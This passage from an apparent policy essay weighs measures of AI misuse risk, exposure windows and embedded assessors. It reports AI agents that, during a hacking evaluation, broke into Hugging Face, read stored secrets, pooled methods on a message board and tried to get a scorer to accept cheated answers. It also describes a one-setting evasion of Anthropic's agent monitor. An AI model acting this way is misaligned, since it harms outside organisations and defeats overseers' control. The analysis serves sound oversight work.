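All six figures can be correct. The model improved a lot, but so did its safeguards, which removed about 75% of the uplift before the rule and 88% afterwards, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Someone who looked only at the capability test would miss the better safeguards. Looking only at the uplift with safeguards would hide how much now depends on them, since the uplift would be more than eight times as high if they failed completely.

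The exposure window can grow while the uplift from one developer's model stays steady, because the window also depends on models that the developer doesn't control. Suppose that before the rule, hospitals finished their defences 240 days after the hosted model's release, and attackers had a good enough open-weight model after 270 days. Two years later, hospitals need 210 days but attackers need only 150, which leaves a window of 60 days. Hospitals have become 30 days faster, perhaps with help from the vetted defenders, but attackers have become 120 days faster. The window would have been 90 days if the hospitals hadn't improved. A growing window therefore doesn't prove that the rule failed, and hospitals can face a changing risk even when the uplift from one model is steady.

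The shorter delay limits misuse of the hosted model but doesn't affect the 60 days in which attackers use someone else's model. The number of vetted defenders rose to 5,000, but that count doesn't measure the share of hospitals they protect.

### How much credit should the rule get?

Before crediting the rule, the regulator has to estimate what developers would have done without it. Developers have their own reasons to improve safeguards, including lawsuits, bad publicity and customers who want a safe product. Anthropic, for example, set up Glasswing and its vetting programme voluntarily. The table shows how much this estimate affects the credit given to the rule in the invented record, where the uplift with safeguards ended at 0.07.

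| Share of uplift that safeguards would have removed without the rule | Uplift without the rule | Reduction due to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 75%, as before the rule | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 85%, because developers were already improving them | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 90%, because the rule took staff away from better protections | 0.06 | −0.01 |

A regulator who compares the model with its helpful-only version would credit the rule with the whole 0.53. That is far too much, because the developer already had safeguards that removed 75% of the uplift. The rule's realistic effect ranges from a large benefit to slight harm.

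A regulator could easily credit a rule for progress it didn't cause. AISI's experts needed about forty times as long to find a universal jailbreak in one model as in another released six months earlier. Any rule introduced between the two releases would have looked very effective, even if the developer had ignored it.

The regulator could compare the record with the trend before the rule, or with developers and products that the rule doesn't cover. It could also introduce the requirements for some products earlier than for others. All of these comparisons would be imperfect, because there are only a few leading developers, they copy each other's safeguards, and a company that improves its product for one country will often sell the same version elsewhere. Internal plans and budgets from before the rule would help, because they'd show which protections the company had already decided to build.

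Two years without a successful attack would also give the regulator almost no evidence about the rule's effect. Attackers would succeed 0.082 times a year without the model, so the total is 0.152 with the rule and 0.172 without it, if safeguards would have reached 85% anyway. If attacks are independent, the chance of two years without a successful one is about 74% with the rule and 71% without it.

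The regulator would also have to check whether testers used the same methods in both years, whether the number of attempts had changed, and how many attackers had moved to other models. Each of these could change the total risk without changing the developer's reported uplift.

### What if nobody intends any harm?

Residual misuse risk, access and the exposure window all assume that somebody wants to cause harm, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026).

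The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on any task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. They feared the scorer would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them no points.

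A calculation of misuse risk would have missed the attack, because there were no malicious attempts. Access would have looked excellent, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and that nobody outside the company had been approved to use. The adaptation buffer, which normally starts with the first public sign of a capability, hadn't begun when the agents broke in. A hacking score could have given some warning that an escape would be dangerous, but it wouldn't have shown how likely the agents were to attempt one.

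To include this kind of harm, a measure of residual risk would have to add the expected damage from agents acting on their own:

R_agents = N × q × (1 − c) × H

N is the number of agent runs a year, including runs inside the company, and q is the chance that a run leads to an attempt at something seriously harmful and unauthorised. The company's controls stop a share c of these attempts, and H is the average damage from an attempt they don't stop.

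For example, suppose a developer has a million runs a year and one in 100,000 leads to such an attempt. Controls stop nine of the ten attempts, and the other does $5 million of damage. If the developer weakens its controls for internal tests and they stop only half of the attempts, the expected damage rises to $25 million, even though the public product and its misuse risk stay the same. OpenAI says its internal tests ran with fewer safeguards than its public products.

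Estimating q and c is the difficult part. AISI's simulated exercise with Astra shows that researchers can measure how often a model attacks outside targets, but the rate fell sharply when the instructions were clearer. Training can also change the rate. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run, and that some earned rewards by exploiting flaws. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model couldn't have caught the incident, which began much earlier in development. A developer would therefore have to measure q throughout training.

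The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but the runs in July were not. About 1,200 agents used the message board, so once one agent found a way through the controls, the others could use the same method. Axios reports that the agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Several layers of protection could have failed together. A developer would need to estimate the chance of one large incident as well as the average number of small ones.

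Other evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to one company. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) summarises an AISI statement that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during AISI's own tests. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says that METR studied four companies and concluded that their models could start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without permission in pursuit of their own goals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". A court has yet to test that allegation.

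The objection is right that a regulator shouldn't use misuse risk to measure all harm. That doesn't mean regulators should aim for lower capability scores instead, because better containment could have stopped the agents without making them worse at hacking. But the objection does give regulators a strong reason to use capability scores as a trigger before a company starts testing or using a model internally, since waiting until release would have been too late.

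### Who favours which measure?

Caputo and colleagues propose sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, in a memo that followed a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Where nobody can estimate the harm well enough, they would use detailed scenarios, and they would use capability only if those fail. They want companies to classify a model repeatedly, from before training until after release, and to fix in advance what they'll do at each tier.

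Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk estimates to set them. Their paper and the one by Caputo and colleagues share an author, Jonas Schuett, and both treat expected harm as the better basis for decisions. They differ mostly on how far to trust today's risk estimates. Past incidents support the position of Caputo and colleagues more strongly in hacking than in biology.

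Stelling and colleagues prefer to measure both a model's dangerous skills and its safeguards. This is useful in the invented record, where a developer whose model improved from 35% to 80% would have to show that its safeguards had improved enough to match.

Toner cares more about whether society adapts in time, as do Bernardi and colleagues. Commey would track how many systems defenders have actually protected. Hendrycks and colleagues give most weight to keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, so access matters most in their view, but even they value restricting it as a way to prevent attacks. None of these researchers argues that having fewer users is good in itself.

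Caputo and colleagues also want standard methods so that regulators can add up the risk from all companies. If ten developers each stayed just below a limit of 0.07 extra successes a year, the total could still approach 0.7. The total would be lower if the same attackers were choosing between the ten models, so a regulator would need to know how much the models' users overlap.

### Can assessors inside the companies supply the figures?

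Most of these measures depend on information only the developer has, such as test results from helpful-only models, the hours its red team spent and the date its staff first noticed a dangerous skill. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work, usually in the developer's own offices. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have on-site inspections.

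METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so it was much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The flaw would lower c in the formula above, but no test of the public model would reveal it.

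The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more limited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says two METR staff and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

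Both companies have since started longer arrangements. The table draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and ITPro's report.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
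| Assessors | Six people from METR, with SecureBio and Accenture in other roles | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access for the main assessors | Roughly that of staff who assess risk, but without customer data, protected legal communications or model architecture | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the task |
| Subject | The company's level of risk, its incidents and its practices | Alignment during training and internal use, and monitoring |
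| Publication | METR publishes its findings. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Assessors publish reports, and Apollo Research can explain the limits on its work |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow assignments, only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of Altman's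 promise.

The missing messages matter for measuring delay. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who led the response in July didn't know about the board. An assessor who could read the messages might have found the May date, while one who saw only the July incident report would probably have measured the delay from too late a date.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessment be continuous, that detailed public reports appear at least every three months, and that serious concerns go to the company's board. They would let developers remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing. They also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before publication. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would be a bad basis for regulation because companies with the worst results would have the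 most reason to withdraw.

Assessors' lack of independence is another weakness. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block unfavourable results. Its possible remedies include pooled funding and a list of auditors that the regulator manages and rotates. Rotation may be hard to arrange soon because few organisations have the skills to do these audits.

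OpenAI's first assessments also concentrate on how models behave, so they'll supply better figures for q and c than for the help criminals get from the public product. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to cover more areas over time. Even then, an assessor inside OpenAI can't see how many criminals are planning attacks or when a hospital installs a patch. Caputo and colleagues suggest that bodies like AISI supply information about threats outside the company. Somebody would also have to collect patching dates from the hospitals to measure the exposure window.
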